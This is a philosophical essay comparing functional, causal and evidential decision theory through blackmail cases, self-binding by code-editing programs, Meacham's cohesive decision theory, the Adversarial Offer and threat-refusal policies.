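Schwarz agrees that an engineer building an agent should consider which problems its dispositions will get it into. He would still build a causalist, but one who cares what happens to others. He adds that causalists with a vengeful streak, like followers of FDT, rarely face blackmail. If the trading program valued defying the researcher at more than $50 million, CDT would tell it to refuse, so the researcher would not threaten it. A defender of FDT objects that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them. The objection seems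 fair if the question is what a program that cares only about money should do. It has less force against Schwarz's claim that an agent can be built to resist blackmail without following FDT.

Schwarz also argues that FDT takes into account more than the agent's own disposition. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, she might never have existed, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore seems to recommend that she have a child. One reader objected that her father's situation can't have been the same, because his existence didn't depend on his own choice. Schwarz replied that she only needs reason to believe it was the same. If he is right, followers of FDT can make themselves miserable for the sake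 of something that their own decisions and dispositions could not have affected.

I find it hard to see how either side could win this argument by pointing to money. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his verdict about blackmail from neutral premises, and he says that Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove theirs either. But an evidentialist who expects to meet the researcher can decide what kind of agent she would like to be without settling this argument. If he predicts accurately enough, EDT, CDT and FDT all imply that she would be better off as someone he expects to refuse.

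### If a fixed procedure had given a different answer

FDT also has a problem that its proponents acknowledge. A decision procedure, understood as a mathematical function, has only one output for a given input. If its output for the blackmailer's letter is "refuse", then supposing that the output is "pay" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. FDT requires the victim to work out what would follow from that supposition, but nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do this.

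*Functional Decision Theory* calls this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. It treats the difficulty as technical, pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. It applies FDT by assuming that the agent already has a diagram showing what depends on her procedure's output, and it leaves open how she could discover these connections from observation.

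Schwarz is less hopeful. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If the victim reasoned this way, she could conclude both that paying would prevent the threat and that it wouldn't. She also has to decide what else to hold fixed, including whether her procedure would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to blackmail.

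Schwarz wonders why the agent can't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays, which is not mathematically impossible. *Functional Decision Theory* considers the related proposal that she imagine using a different procedure. But the blackmailer has studied her actual procedure, so for his forecast to change, she must imagine him predicting as though that procedure behaved differently. This brings back the supposition she was trying to avoid.

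MacAskill thinks that without an account of these suppositions, FDT is just a "promissory note". He asks how FDT applies to a Newcomb predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run or represent anyone's procedure, so an agent following FDT would presumably treat the forecast as fixed and take both boxes.

A blackmailer might rely on nationality too. If this made him right 70 per cent of the time, payers would lose $70 million on average and refusers $45 million, but FDT would recommend that his victims pay. This seems right to me, because an English victim who resolves to refuse is still English and will receive just as many threats. The 60 per cent threshold applies under FDT only when the forecast depends on the victim's procedure. It is less clear whether it applies when the blackmailer studies her past choices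 or a detailed account of how she reasons. MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between reading such signs and modelling her procedure, yet somewhere between the two FDT has to switch from recommending that she pay to recommending that she refuse.

Searching for proofs makes the suppositions precise, but the method assumes a way of determining whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always do, and it doesn't handle chance. Soares and Fallenstein also show that it can go wrong when it evaluates the options of a very simple program that always gives the same answer. Since the program provably never gives any other answer, every claim about what would happen if it did is provable, including the claim that the result would be excellent.

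To deal with chance, one might instead calculate probabilities conditional on the procedure giving a particular answer. But if the procedure in fact answers "refuse", it cannot answer "pay", and anyone certain of this would have to condition on an event with probability zero to evaluate paying. Evidentialists face the same difficulty when they consider refusing a perfect predictor.

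## Changing one's decision rule before the threat arrives

An evidentialist who expects blackmail can use EDT to decide whether to keep following EDT, without settling which theory is true. The answer depends on what she already knows when she asks, whereas for a causalist it depends on what the blackmailer has already done.

### Binding oneself in time

Suppose the trading program learns that the researcher from Counterfactual Blackmail, who releases his virus only if he expects payment, will read its code next week. Today it can edit the code so that it will refuse to pay him. If it does, he will not release the virus. Otherwise he will, and the program will pay $100 million. CDT and EDT both recommend the edit, because it would cause him to predict a refusal and would also be good evidence that he will predict one. If he never makes mistakes, a program following either theory would pay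 up to $100 million for the chance to make the edit. If he is right 90 per cent of the time, that chance is worth $75 million, because the program expects to lose $90 million without the edit and $15 million with it.

In other problems, agents who follow the two theories value binding differently. The table shows the most each would pay for it before anyone has made a forecast or sent a letter.

| | Evidentialist | Causalist |
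|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail, perfect predictor | $100 million | $100 million |
| Termite letter, perfect sender, 1 per cent chance of termites | $990 | Nothing |
| Newcomb's problem, 90 per cent accuracy | Nothing | $799,000 |

The causalist pays nothing in the termite case because he would refuse anyway, and the evidentialist pays nothing in Newcomb's problem because she would take one box anyway. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adds the baseball bets. Before the first announcement, an evidentialist would bind herself to back the Yankees throughout. Over ten games, that turns an expected loss of $7 into an expected gain of $7.

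"Binding" could mean willpower, the ability to make a plan and stick to it. As Meacham points out, willpower doesn't help someone who always does what her theory recommends at the time, since an evidentialist would have to violate EDT to carry out a plan to refuse. She needs an extra option now that settles what she will do later, such as signing a contract or, for a program, editing its own code.

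A causalist's reason to bind can quickly disappear. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. Before the copy is made, CDT recommends that the program edit its code so that it will cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. Afterwards, CDT recommends leaving the code alone, because neither program's edit can affect the other. More generally, they argue that a program following CDT would replace it with a rule that takes account of predictions the program can still influence, but not of predictions based on its earlier code.

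### Being paid to give up EDT

Suppose a stranger offers an evidentialist money to become a causalist permanently and can check that she has done so. EDT treats the change like any other act, so she compares the money with what she expects to lose by deciding differently afterwards. If she expects to face Newcomb's problem once, with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, the change will cost her $799,000 in expected winnings, so she would accept only a larger payment. If she expects only termite letters, she would change without being paid.

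The stranger might instead threaten to burn down her house unless she gives up EDT. Once he has made a credible threat, both EDT and CDT recommend giving in if losing the house would be worse for her than giving up EDT. But if he threatens only people he expects to give in, both theories recommend that she bind herself beforehand never to change her decision rule under threat.

Neither the money nor the threat affects whether EDT is true. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards various beliefs about rationality, and he conceded that it could then be rational to hold false ones. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, supposes that the demon rewards the belief that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie, but the reward wouldn't make that belief true.

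Rewards for beliefs can also be hard to collect. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, notes that someone who pays a hypnotist to give her a useful belief can't keep it if she remembers why she has it, so the hypnotist must also make her forget. The stranger's offer is easier to accept because he is paying for a change in how the recipient chooses, rather than in what she believes. A program could make that change by editing its code.

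### A blackmailer who already has the code

Binding is less simple in Retro Blackmail, another case from Soares and Fallenstein. The demand is still $100 million, and the virus would still cost the program and the researcher $150 million each. But when the program gets its chance to edit itself, the researcher already has a copy of its original code and hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. He knows the program will have this chance, so he works out from the old code whether it will bind itself to refuse.

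A causalist program can't affect what he concludes from the old code. Let p be the probability that he releases the virus. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, sets out the comparison, here in millions of dollars:

Expected loss if the program binds itself: 150p

Expected loss if it doesn't: 100p

Unless p is 0, the program does better by CDT's standards if it stays unbound and pays. It would pay up to 50p million dollars to avoid binding itself. Soares and Fallenstein say it might pay $49 million, which is just under the $50 million limit when p is 1.

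A program can be certain, without contradiction, that the virus is coming. If it is sure that its original code leads it to stay unbound and pay, it should also be sure that the researcher will discover this. It could then spend $49 million to avoid binding itself and pay the researcher another $100 million, while a program whose original code led it to bind itself would lose nothing.

A causalist program wouldn't benefit from a chance to bind itself before the researcher obtains the code, because no later edit can affect what its original code was. If the researcher inspected the program again before releasing the virus, binding itself would affect his decision, and CDT would recommend it.

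Soares and Fallenstein think that even a version of CDT that chooses policies would pay this blackmailer. Barnett disagrees. He identifies an agent's policy with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements its decision procedure, which here is the program's original code. The researcher's copy came from that code, so the policy affects his forecast, and a program that chooses by the effects of its policy should refuse to pay. Barnett finds it incoherent to assume that the program's decision will show up in its original code while denying that its choice of policy influences that code. A traditional causalist would answer that nothing a program does on Tuesday can alter what its code was on Monday, and would object in much the same way to Barnett's view that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem.

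### Whether EDT has the same weakness

An evidentialist program facing Retro Blackmail treats its choice as evidence of what the researcher foresaw from its old code. He has probably foreseen whether it will bind itself, so he probably won't release the virus if it does and probably will if it doesn't. If he is equally accurate in both cases, the program's expected losses are the same as those of refusers and payers in Counterfactual Blackmail, so binding is again better when his accuracy exceeds 60 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, an evidentialist program would pay up to $75 million to bind itself, even though the researcher already has its code.

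This calculation assumes that the program's choice is evidence about the forecast. If the program could read its original code and work out what the researcher will conclude, its choice would provide no further evidence, as in Eells's tickle defence. If it already knew that the virus was coming, it would expect to lose $50 million more by binding itself, so it would decline, as a causalist does.

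Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT suffers from similar instability for similar reasons. That is misleading about Retro Blackmail, where EDT recommends binding unless the program knows too much about the forecast. But in the termite letter case, EDT does recommend binding at one time and resist it at another. Before any letter arrives, the homeowner would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. If she then hears that a letter from the sender is on her doormat, she would pay up to $999,000 to avoid being bound, because if she were bound to refuse, the letter would mean that she has termites. The forecast and the state of the house have not changed, and she has learned only that a letter has come.

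A causalist therefore has to bind himself while he can still affect the forecast, and an evidentialist has to do it before she gets the bad news. This gives the evidentialist an advantage when the forecast is old. With transparent boxes, as Meacham explains, she will bind herself to take one box if she hasn't yet looked. A causalist won't do so if the predictor acted before he was born. But if the evidentialist's very first beliefs included what was in the boxes, EDT would never recommend binding herself to leave the $1,000.

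### Whether a rule that recommends its own replacement is false

Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision, so one can ask whether a rule recommends itself. Meacham notes that even a good rule needn't always recommend itself. A drinker likes the atmosphere in a bar but expects to give in to temptation if she goes. EDT recommends staying at home, though it ranks a plan of going and not drinking higher. The mismatch is due to the drinker's weakness rather than a flaw in EDT. Meacham therefore sets aside people who expect to forget things, to change what they want, or to break the rule. EDT still fails to recommend itself in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because before the agent looks, it ranks a plan of taking one box above the plan an evidentialist will follow.

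CDT fails in a case called Satan's Apple. Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each half the size of the one before, and she will be expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other slices, taking any one slice gives her a little more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled. A causalist therefore takes every slice, although CDT ranks a plan to stop after a hundred much higher than a plan to take them all.

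Meacham regards these failures as a reason to look for another rule. Parfit denies that a theory is false merely because it recommends believing a different one. He discusses the Self-interest Theory, on which the rational act is the one the agent can expect to be best for her. If false beliefs about rationality would be better for her, this theory may recommend acquiring them. It doesn't fail in its own terms, because the aim it gives her is to do well, not to have true beliefs. A defender of EDT can say the same about an evidentialist who edits her own rule. EDT recommends the edit as the best act available, without implying that the new rule is true.

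### The threat-ignorer and the coconut

Parfit tests this position with an example in which two people share a desert island. Both are transparent, meaning that neither can deceive the other, and neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. One then turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and by threatening to set it off he makes the other man his slave.

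The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who ignores threats even when he knows that this will be worse for him. The threat-fulfiller can see the change, and he knows that making another threat would oblige him to blow them both up. This works only because the threat-fulfiller hasn't already committed himself to ignoring such a change. According to the Self-interest Theory, it is rational for the slave to make this change and, if the change requires it, to come to believe that ignoring threats is rational.

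Then, by bad luck, the threat-fulfiller forgets for a moment that the other man ignores threats, and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks this refusal is irrational, because it is disastrous for the threat-ignorer and better for no one, even though it was rational for him to become someone who would refuse. A trading program that has bound itself to refuse is in a similar position if the researcher misjudges it and releases the virus.

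Gauthier believed that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (Darwall 1986) describes Gauthier's argument for "constrained maximization", a theory on which people should keep mutually beneficial agreements and otherwise do whatever is best for themselves. Gauthier concluded that this theory is correct because people often do better if they accept it, since others will then make agreements with them. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection. If the Self-interest Theory is true, constrained maximization is false, because the two conflict. If the Self-interest Theory is false, what it tells people to accept is irrelevant. The same objection applies to the argument that refusing threats must be rational because EDT recommends binding oneself to refuse them.

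Gauthier at first accepted that the man should refuse to hand over the coconut. He later held that one should act on a disposition only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replies by supposing that the disposition once saved the man's life and that a rescue party has just landed. The man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut, but on Gauthier's revised view he should refuse and die. Similarly, if being bound to refuse has already saved the trading program $100 million by deterring one researcher, the program should refuse a mistaken threat now, even though refusing costs $50 million more than paying.

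Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be benefiting the person at the time of the act. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut. But people could also rationally break promises whenever doing so was secret and profitable, and Gauthier wanted to show that keeping promises is rational.

Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, since this might prevent an attack, but irrational to retaliate if the attack came. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the intention, and that any acts it leads to are unwelcome side effects. His answer seems right about an enemy who responds to intentions, but it is harder to apply to a researcher who predicts the act itself. If the researcher's predictions are never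 wrong, no program that would pay can get the benefits of being one that would refuse.

In another case, which Parfit takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. Barnett sees nothing irrational in what the man does next, since his actions lead to the best outcome available. But Parfit adds that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does. If the man now burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he achieves nothing, and it is hard to believe he is acting rationally.

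### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne say that if agents lose only because they can't bind themselves, we shouldn't blame their decision rule. Meacham observes that this would excuse EDT's losses with transparent boxes and in the baseball bets. It would not excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before the causalist was born, since binding would not help the causalist then. Meacham rejects the excuse anyway, because saying that an agent would do well if she could bind herself just means that she would do well in a different situation. He thinks the excuse would be fair if no rule could avoid the losses without binding, but he constructs a rule that does.

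Under his "cohesive decision theory", an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the start. Let S be a plan that covers every decision she might face, and let Pr₀ and U₀ be her initial probabilities and utilities. In the evidential version, summing over every way w that the world might be:

Cohesive expected utility of S = Σ Pr₀(w | S) × U₀(w)

She finds the plan with the highest total and does what it prescribes for her present situation. This takes neither willpower nor an earlier commitment. She refuses to pay when she receives the termite letter, and even in Retro Blackmail she refuses to pay a sufficiently accurate researcher.

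This amounts to applying EDT to policies while setting aside all of the agent's evidence. Meacham uses the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence, because he thinks it would be arbitrary to use whatever beliefs she happened to have first. One might object that she should do what is reasonable by her current beliefs, but he replies that this assumes the standard theory of what is reasonable. Her plan also takes account of what she has learned, because it can prescribe different acts for different states of belief.

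Meacham admits that his rule has awkward consequences. Its evidential version recommends leaving the $1,000 behind when people can see what is in both boxes. The rule also recommends that the drinker go to the bar, although she will probably start drinking, because it ranks plans by how well they would turn out if she kept to them.

Barnett gives a related warning about acting as if one had committed oneself, using an example based on a suggestion by Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to a woman, but she gets a $100 discount if she preregistered last year. The best plan was to preregister and then join, but joining now won't get her the discount if she didn't preregister. She can't remember whether she did, and thinks the probability that she did is p. She expects to gain 100p − 50 dollars by joining, so joining is worthwhile only if p is at least one half.

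A trading program that adopts Meacham's rule too late has the same problem. Suppose the researcher correctly inferred from its old code that it would not change in time, and has already released the virus. Refusing then costs the program $50 million more than paying and deters nobody. EDT recommends adopting the rule while the program is waiting to hear from a sufficiently accurate researcher, but recommends against it once his message has arrived.

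## An offer on which causal decision theorists lose money

A causalist who leaves Newcomb's problem with only $1,000 can say that the million was never available to him, and one who pays the researcher who has the virus can say that he avoided a larger loss. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case in which a causalist chooses to give up money he could simply keep.

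### The Adversarial Offer

A seller has two closed boxes. A buyer may purchase at most one of them, for $1. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she thought he would not buy. They both know that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. The buyer has no coin or other random device whose result she can't foresee.

| What the seller predicted | Box 1 | Box 2 |
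|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

If he buys a box, there is a 75 per cent chance that she foresaw this and left it empty. His average result is therefore:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidentialist uses this figure, because it is the expected result conditional on buying. Declining is worth $0, so she declines.

A causalist asks how likely each box is to contain money without supposing that he buys it. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 and neither. Then:

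Pr(money in box 1) = p₂ + p₀

Pr(money in box 2) = p₁ + p₀

Since p₁, p₂ and p₀ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so they can't both be below one half. The causalist must therefore value at least one box at $1.50 or more. He buys that box for $1, expecting a profit of at least $0.50. After paying, he treats his purchase as evidence like any other and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75.

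The causalist's usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem doesn't support this purchase. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would tell him to take both boxes whatever she saw. A friend who had seen inside the seller's boxes would always tell him to buy one, since the seller never leaves both empty, but which one would depend on what she had seen. If the seller expected him to buy box 1, buying it is worse than declining. The causalist can fairly point out, though, that an evidentialist who declines is probably turning down two boxes with $3 in each.

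The seller only has to predict which box a causalist will buy more accurately than a random guess, which would be right half the time. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. CDT still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but buyers get back an average of 94.5 cents for each dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a website where people play rock-paper-scissors against a program that tries to predict their moves. By October 2020 the program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

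They also think the case is harder to ignore than Newcomb's problem. A causalist may not care how he would do against a predictor he will never meet, but anyone who can predict him has a financial reason to make him this offer.

### Paying to avoid the offer

The causalist loses only on average in the Adversarial Offer, and causalists and evidentialists disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes his loss certain.

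1. On Sunday, the seller predicts what the buyer will do on Tuesday and fills the boxes.
2. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict his answer, and he can't commit himself to a course of action for Tuesday.
3. On Tuesday, if he didn't pay, she offers him the boxes.

On Monday, the causalist knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, although he may not know which. He also knows that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. He therefore prefers to pay $0.20, and does. He is now certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

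An evidentialist who knew on Monday that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20. As in Wells's game with the coin and the light, the critic should object to the later purchase, not the fee.

In versions of Newcomb's problem, both theories change their advice about binding oneself. CDT's advice changes once the predictor has made his forecast, and EDT's changes once the chooser has seen what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that these events explain the changes, but point out that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction, and the buyer learns nothing. His valuation changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

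He could avoid paying by following the best plan he could have committed to on Monday, since buying nothing is a better plan than paying $0.20. In the original Adversarial Offer he has no earlier choice, so he would still buy a box. The rule also makes irrelevant choices matter. Suppose a predictor scans him on Friday and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If Saturday's choice is his first, he takes both boxes. But if he had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, he takes one box, because on Thursday he could still have influenced the scan.

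### Related arguments

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* uses a case in which the safe option earns more. An envelope contains $40, and two boxes contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take one of the boxes, he put all $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. A causalist's valuations of the two boxes must add up to $100, so she values at least one of them at $50 or more, above the envelope's $40.

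Spencer then lets the chooser decide between facing this problem and entering a room where she receives $35. A causalist who knows that she will follow CDT, and who thinks the predictor is nearly perfect, expects almost nothing from the boxes and takes the $35. Spencer argues that this conflicts with a principle causalists should accept, that a rational agent who knows some option in one decision would pay $40 prefers that decision to one in which every option pays $35.

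In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski adds bets to Death in Damascus. While the causalist is choosing a city, he thinks he has an even chance of escaping Death. He can give up 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if he survives. CDT values this bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it. Once he has acted, he is sure that Death is waiting for him. A bookmaker then offers him 0.5 units in exchange for 3 units if he survives. He accepts, the two 3-unit payouts cancel, and he has lost 0.5 units whether he lives or dies.

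Demski concludes that the value CDT gives an act should equal its expected value conditional on the agent performing it, because otherwise a bookmaker can exploit the difference. The argument applies only to acts the agent thinks he might perform, and the possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less likely. So it doesn't show that a causalist should take one box in Newcomb's problem. If he is certain he will take both, he and the evidentialist agree on the expected value of taking both. They disagree only about the value of taking one, which he is sure he won't do.

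Ahmed's case, Betting on the Past, doesn't need a predictor. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, but that she still acts freely. She must take one of two bets on the proposition P, that the past state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
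| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Ahmed says that CDT recommends Bet 1 because Suzie can't change the past, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could take any amount of money from someone who kept choosing Bet 1 by repeating the game.

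Schwarz replies in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that, on this wording, Suzie can make P false by taking Bet 1, so CDT recommends Bet 2. In Ahmed's more careful version, P describes only the condition of the world long ago. There Schwarz inclines to the choice that Ahmed condemns, because the case looks to him like Newcomb's problem. He also asks how the bookmaker would find out who had won. If the bookmaker just watches what Suzie does, her act determines the payout, and CDT again recommends Bet 2. To exploit a causalist, the bookmaker would have to settle the bet by examining the distant past. The case may still be a problem for CDT, but it is a much less practical way of making money than the Adversarial Offer.

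Other causalists have revised their theory in response to cases like Suzie's. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) defend a version called Selective Causal Decision Theory. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that it handles Ahmed's examples well but doubts that it always recommends taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. That recommendation is the main reason for being a causalist.

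### Deliberating until one's beliefs settle

Many causalists would say that the buyer in the Adversarial Offer stops thinking too early. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) describes how the buyer should continue, by treating his own leanings as evidence about the prediction and recalculating until nothing changes, as in Skyrms's model.

Suppose the buyer starts by leaning towards box 1. The seller has then probably predicted this, so box 2 looks better and the buyer leans towards that instead. He settles when he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box. Each box then has at least an even chance of containing $3, so both still look worth buying. He never settles on declining, because the more he leans towards declining, the more likely it is that both boxes are full. Solomon finds that, for the same reason, deliberation doesn't lead to Spencer's envelope.

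In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz draws a different conclusion from this process. He thinks an agent should choose an act only if it has the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. The buyer can't rationally decide on either box or on declining, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, she will be right only half the time. The buyer then gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, does better than the evidentialist, and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

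But the seller is right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer's indecision needn't prevent that. She may have a very good idea which box he will end up buying even if he has none. Once his beliefs have settled, he values each box at $1.50, even though he knows that the one he buys will probably be empty. Schwarz accepts that there is no stable choice if the seller can foresee how the indecision will end. Buying doesn't appeal to him, and he suggests that declining is intuitively better, but he can also understand the view that no option is rationally permitted or forbidden. On that view, CDT requires the buyer neither to buy at a loss nor to decline.

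Solomon himself proposes that causalists may be averse to risk. In Lara Buchak's theory, an agent can give the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities, for instance by squaring the probabilities. An even chance of $3 then counts as 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so the buyer declines. But once he is confident that he will decline, each box is at least 75 per cent likely to contain money. Even after squaring, a box is then worth at least about $1.69, so he wants to buy one again. Solomon acknowledges that someone who is confident enough that the predictor foresaw her taking the envelope will prefer a box.

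Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more promising change. The buyer could consider a range of probabilities instead of a single one and judge each option by the probabilities that make it worst. For each box, some of these probabilities make it fairly likely to be empty, so he declines to buy, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He keeps the causalist's preference for acts that are better whatever the predictor did, but he no longer maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

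### Ratifiable choices and coin tosses

A causalist could also restrict himself to ratifiable acts, those that still look best once he supposes that he has decided on them. But this requirement rules out all three of the buyer's options, as it ruled out all of Tereza's in Damascus. If he has decided on box 1, he would rather have box 2, and vice versa. If he has decided to decline, both boxes are probably full and he would rather buy one.

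It becomes more useful if he has a coin whose result the seller can't predict. Choosing a box by tossing the coin is then ratifiable and earns him $0.50 on average. But CDT alone never gives him a reason to toss it. At best he is indifferent between the boxes, so he could just as well break ties alphabetically, and the seller could learn that he does.

She can also change the rules by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that he will toss a coin. She can predict that he will toss it even though she can't predict how it will land. If he decides to toss it, he should expect two empty boxes and would rather not buy, so tossing is no longer ratifiable. This change doesn't guarantee her a profit, because a causalist who thinks she expected a coin toss may decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore imagine a seller who watches the buyer choose and removes the money if she sees him toss a coin.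 Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar, so he doesn't, and the original argument applies to him.

Some agents, such as deterministic programs, can't randomise, and a seller with their source code can predict them perfectly. A causalist who insists that rational agents must be unpredictable has to say that such programs can't follow CDT, which would leave the theory with no advice for agents that other people can inspect.

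### Denying that the losses show irrationality

When told that they end up poorer, causalists usually answer that evidentialists are given better opportunities. The seller does typically leave two full boxes for an evidentialist and only one for a causalist, but this doesn't explain the causalist's loss. The evidentialist buys nothing, so she gains nothing from the extra $3, and the causalist could have declined without losing anything, whatever the seller had predicted. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, he couldn't have got the million by taking one box if the predictor had left it empty.

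The $0.20 payment is easier to defend if one judges each choice separately. Schwarz discusses a similar case from Gallow, in which a chooser takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. If the predictor expected her to keep her box, it contains nothing and the next one contains $100. If he expected her to swap, her box contains a debt of $100 and the next one contains nothing. A causalist swaps because the next box is worth $100 more whatever the predictor expected. If the predictor is infallible, the causalist loses $60, while an evidentialist keeps her box and breaks even.

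Gallow compares the causalist's earlier and later selves to people who each act sensibly but together ruin a common pasture. Schwarz objects that such people want different things, whereas both selves want the same total payoff. He thinks the predictor simply gives causalists worse boxes, as in Newcomb's problem. This seems a better defence of swapping than of buying in the Adversarial Offer, because swapping improves the causalist's position whatever the predictor did.

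Spencer also denies that being exploited over several choices proves someone irrational, even though he thinks CDT is false. His example, adapted from Ahmed, starts with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box contains $10. The opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected the chooser to leave the $10, and a $50 debt if he expected her to take both boxes. Before looking inside, she must also make one of two bets. She can stake $75 to win $25 if the prediction was right, or $25 to win $75 if it was wrong.

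An agent who leaves the $10 and bets that the predictor was wrong is guaranteed $25. But a causalist knows that, whatever he does first, he will bet that the reliable predictor was right. If he thinks the two predictions are equally likely, he expects to lose $25 by taking one box, so he takes both and is certain to lose $15. Spencer finds neither step irrational. He rejects CDT because it violates his principle about guaranteed payoffs, not because its followers lose money.

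### Using the argument against causalists

The first two steps of the argument from exploitation hold in the Adversarial Offer when "CDT" replaces "EDT". Causalists foreseeably lose money to a seller who knows how they decide, and they lose it because they buy. The seller fills the boxes by the same rule for everybody and takes nothing from anyone who declines, so she isn't hostile to causalists as such. If the third step is sound and such losses count against a theory of rational choice, they count against CDT as well as EDT.

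A causalist might try to limit the third step to losses that an agent could certainly have avoided. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, states the principle behind two-boxing roughly as a rule against choosing an act when you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Buying a box from the seller doesn't violate this principle, because the buyer doesn't know that declining would be better. But Ahmed argues that whatever supports the principle for single choices also supports it for sequences. The causalist who pays $0.20 violates the sequential version, since he knows that refusing both offers would cost him nothing. So does the evidentialist who pays $2,000 not to see Wells's light, since she could look for free and then take the box on the same terms. The principle therefore doesn't favour CDT over EDT.

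A critic can still use the argument if he recommends a theory that avoids both kinds of loss, such as FDT, whose followers refuse to pay when they receive the termite letter and decline the seller's boxes. Choosing policies isn't enough to avoid both losses, because a causalist who does so still buys a box in the original offer.

The Adversarial Offer gives an evidentialist a reason not to become a causalist just because she expects termite letters. As a causalist, she would stop paying in response to the letters but start buying boxes from anyone who could predict her choices. If she can bind herself before a letter comes, she does better to commit to not paying in response to one and keep following EDT when someone offers her a box.

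## Refusing unfair demands in the ultimatum game and in Chicken

An evidentialist who can bind herself before anyone threatens her must still choose a policy, and the obvious one is never to give in to threats. This policy would protect her from the researcher with the virus if he predicted her well enough, and its defenders think it would protect her from nearly everyone else too.

### Why nobody would threaten a rock

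*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's case for the policy. He adds a third option, Nuke, to a Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player chooses it, both get −100. One player can now announce that he will defect, and that he will choose Nuke unless the other cooperates. Someone who compares a small loss with a loss of 100 will cooperate. But the first player has no reason to threaten a rock that always defects, because the threat would achieve nothing and carrying it out would leave him with −100 too.

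Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should never do worse than a rock would in her place. She gains from being able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, such as a move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but not from being able to respond to threats. He makes one exception, for an opponent who will accept a loss to punish her for deciding in a particular way.

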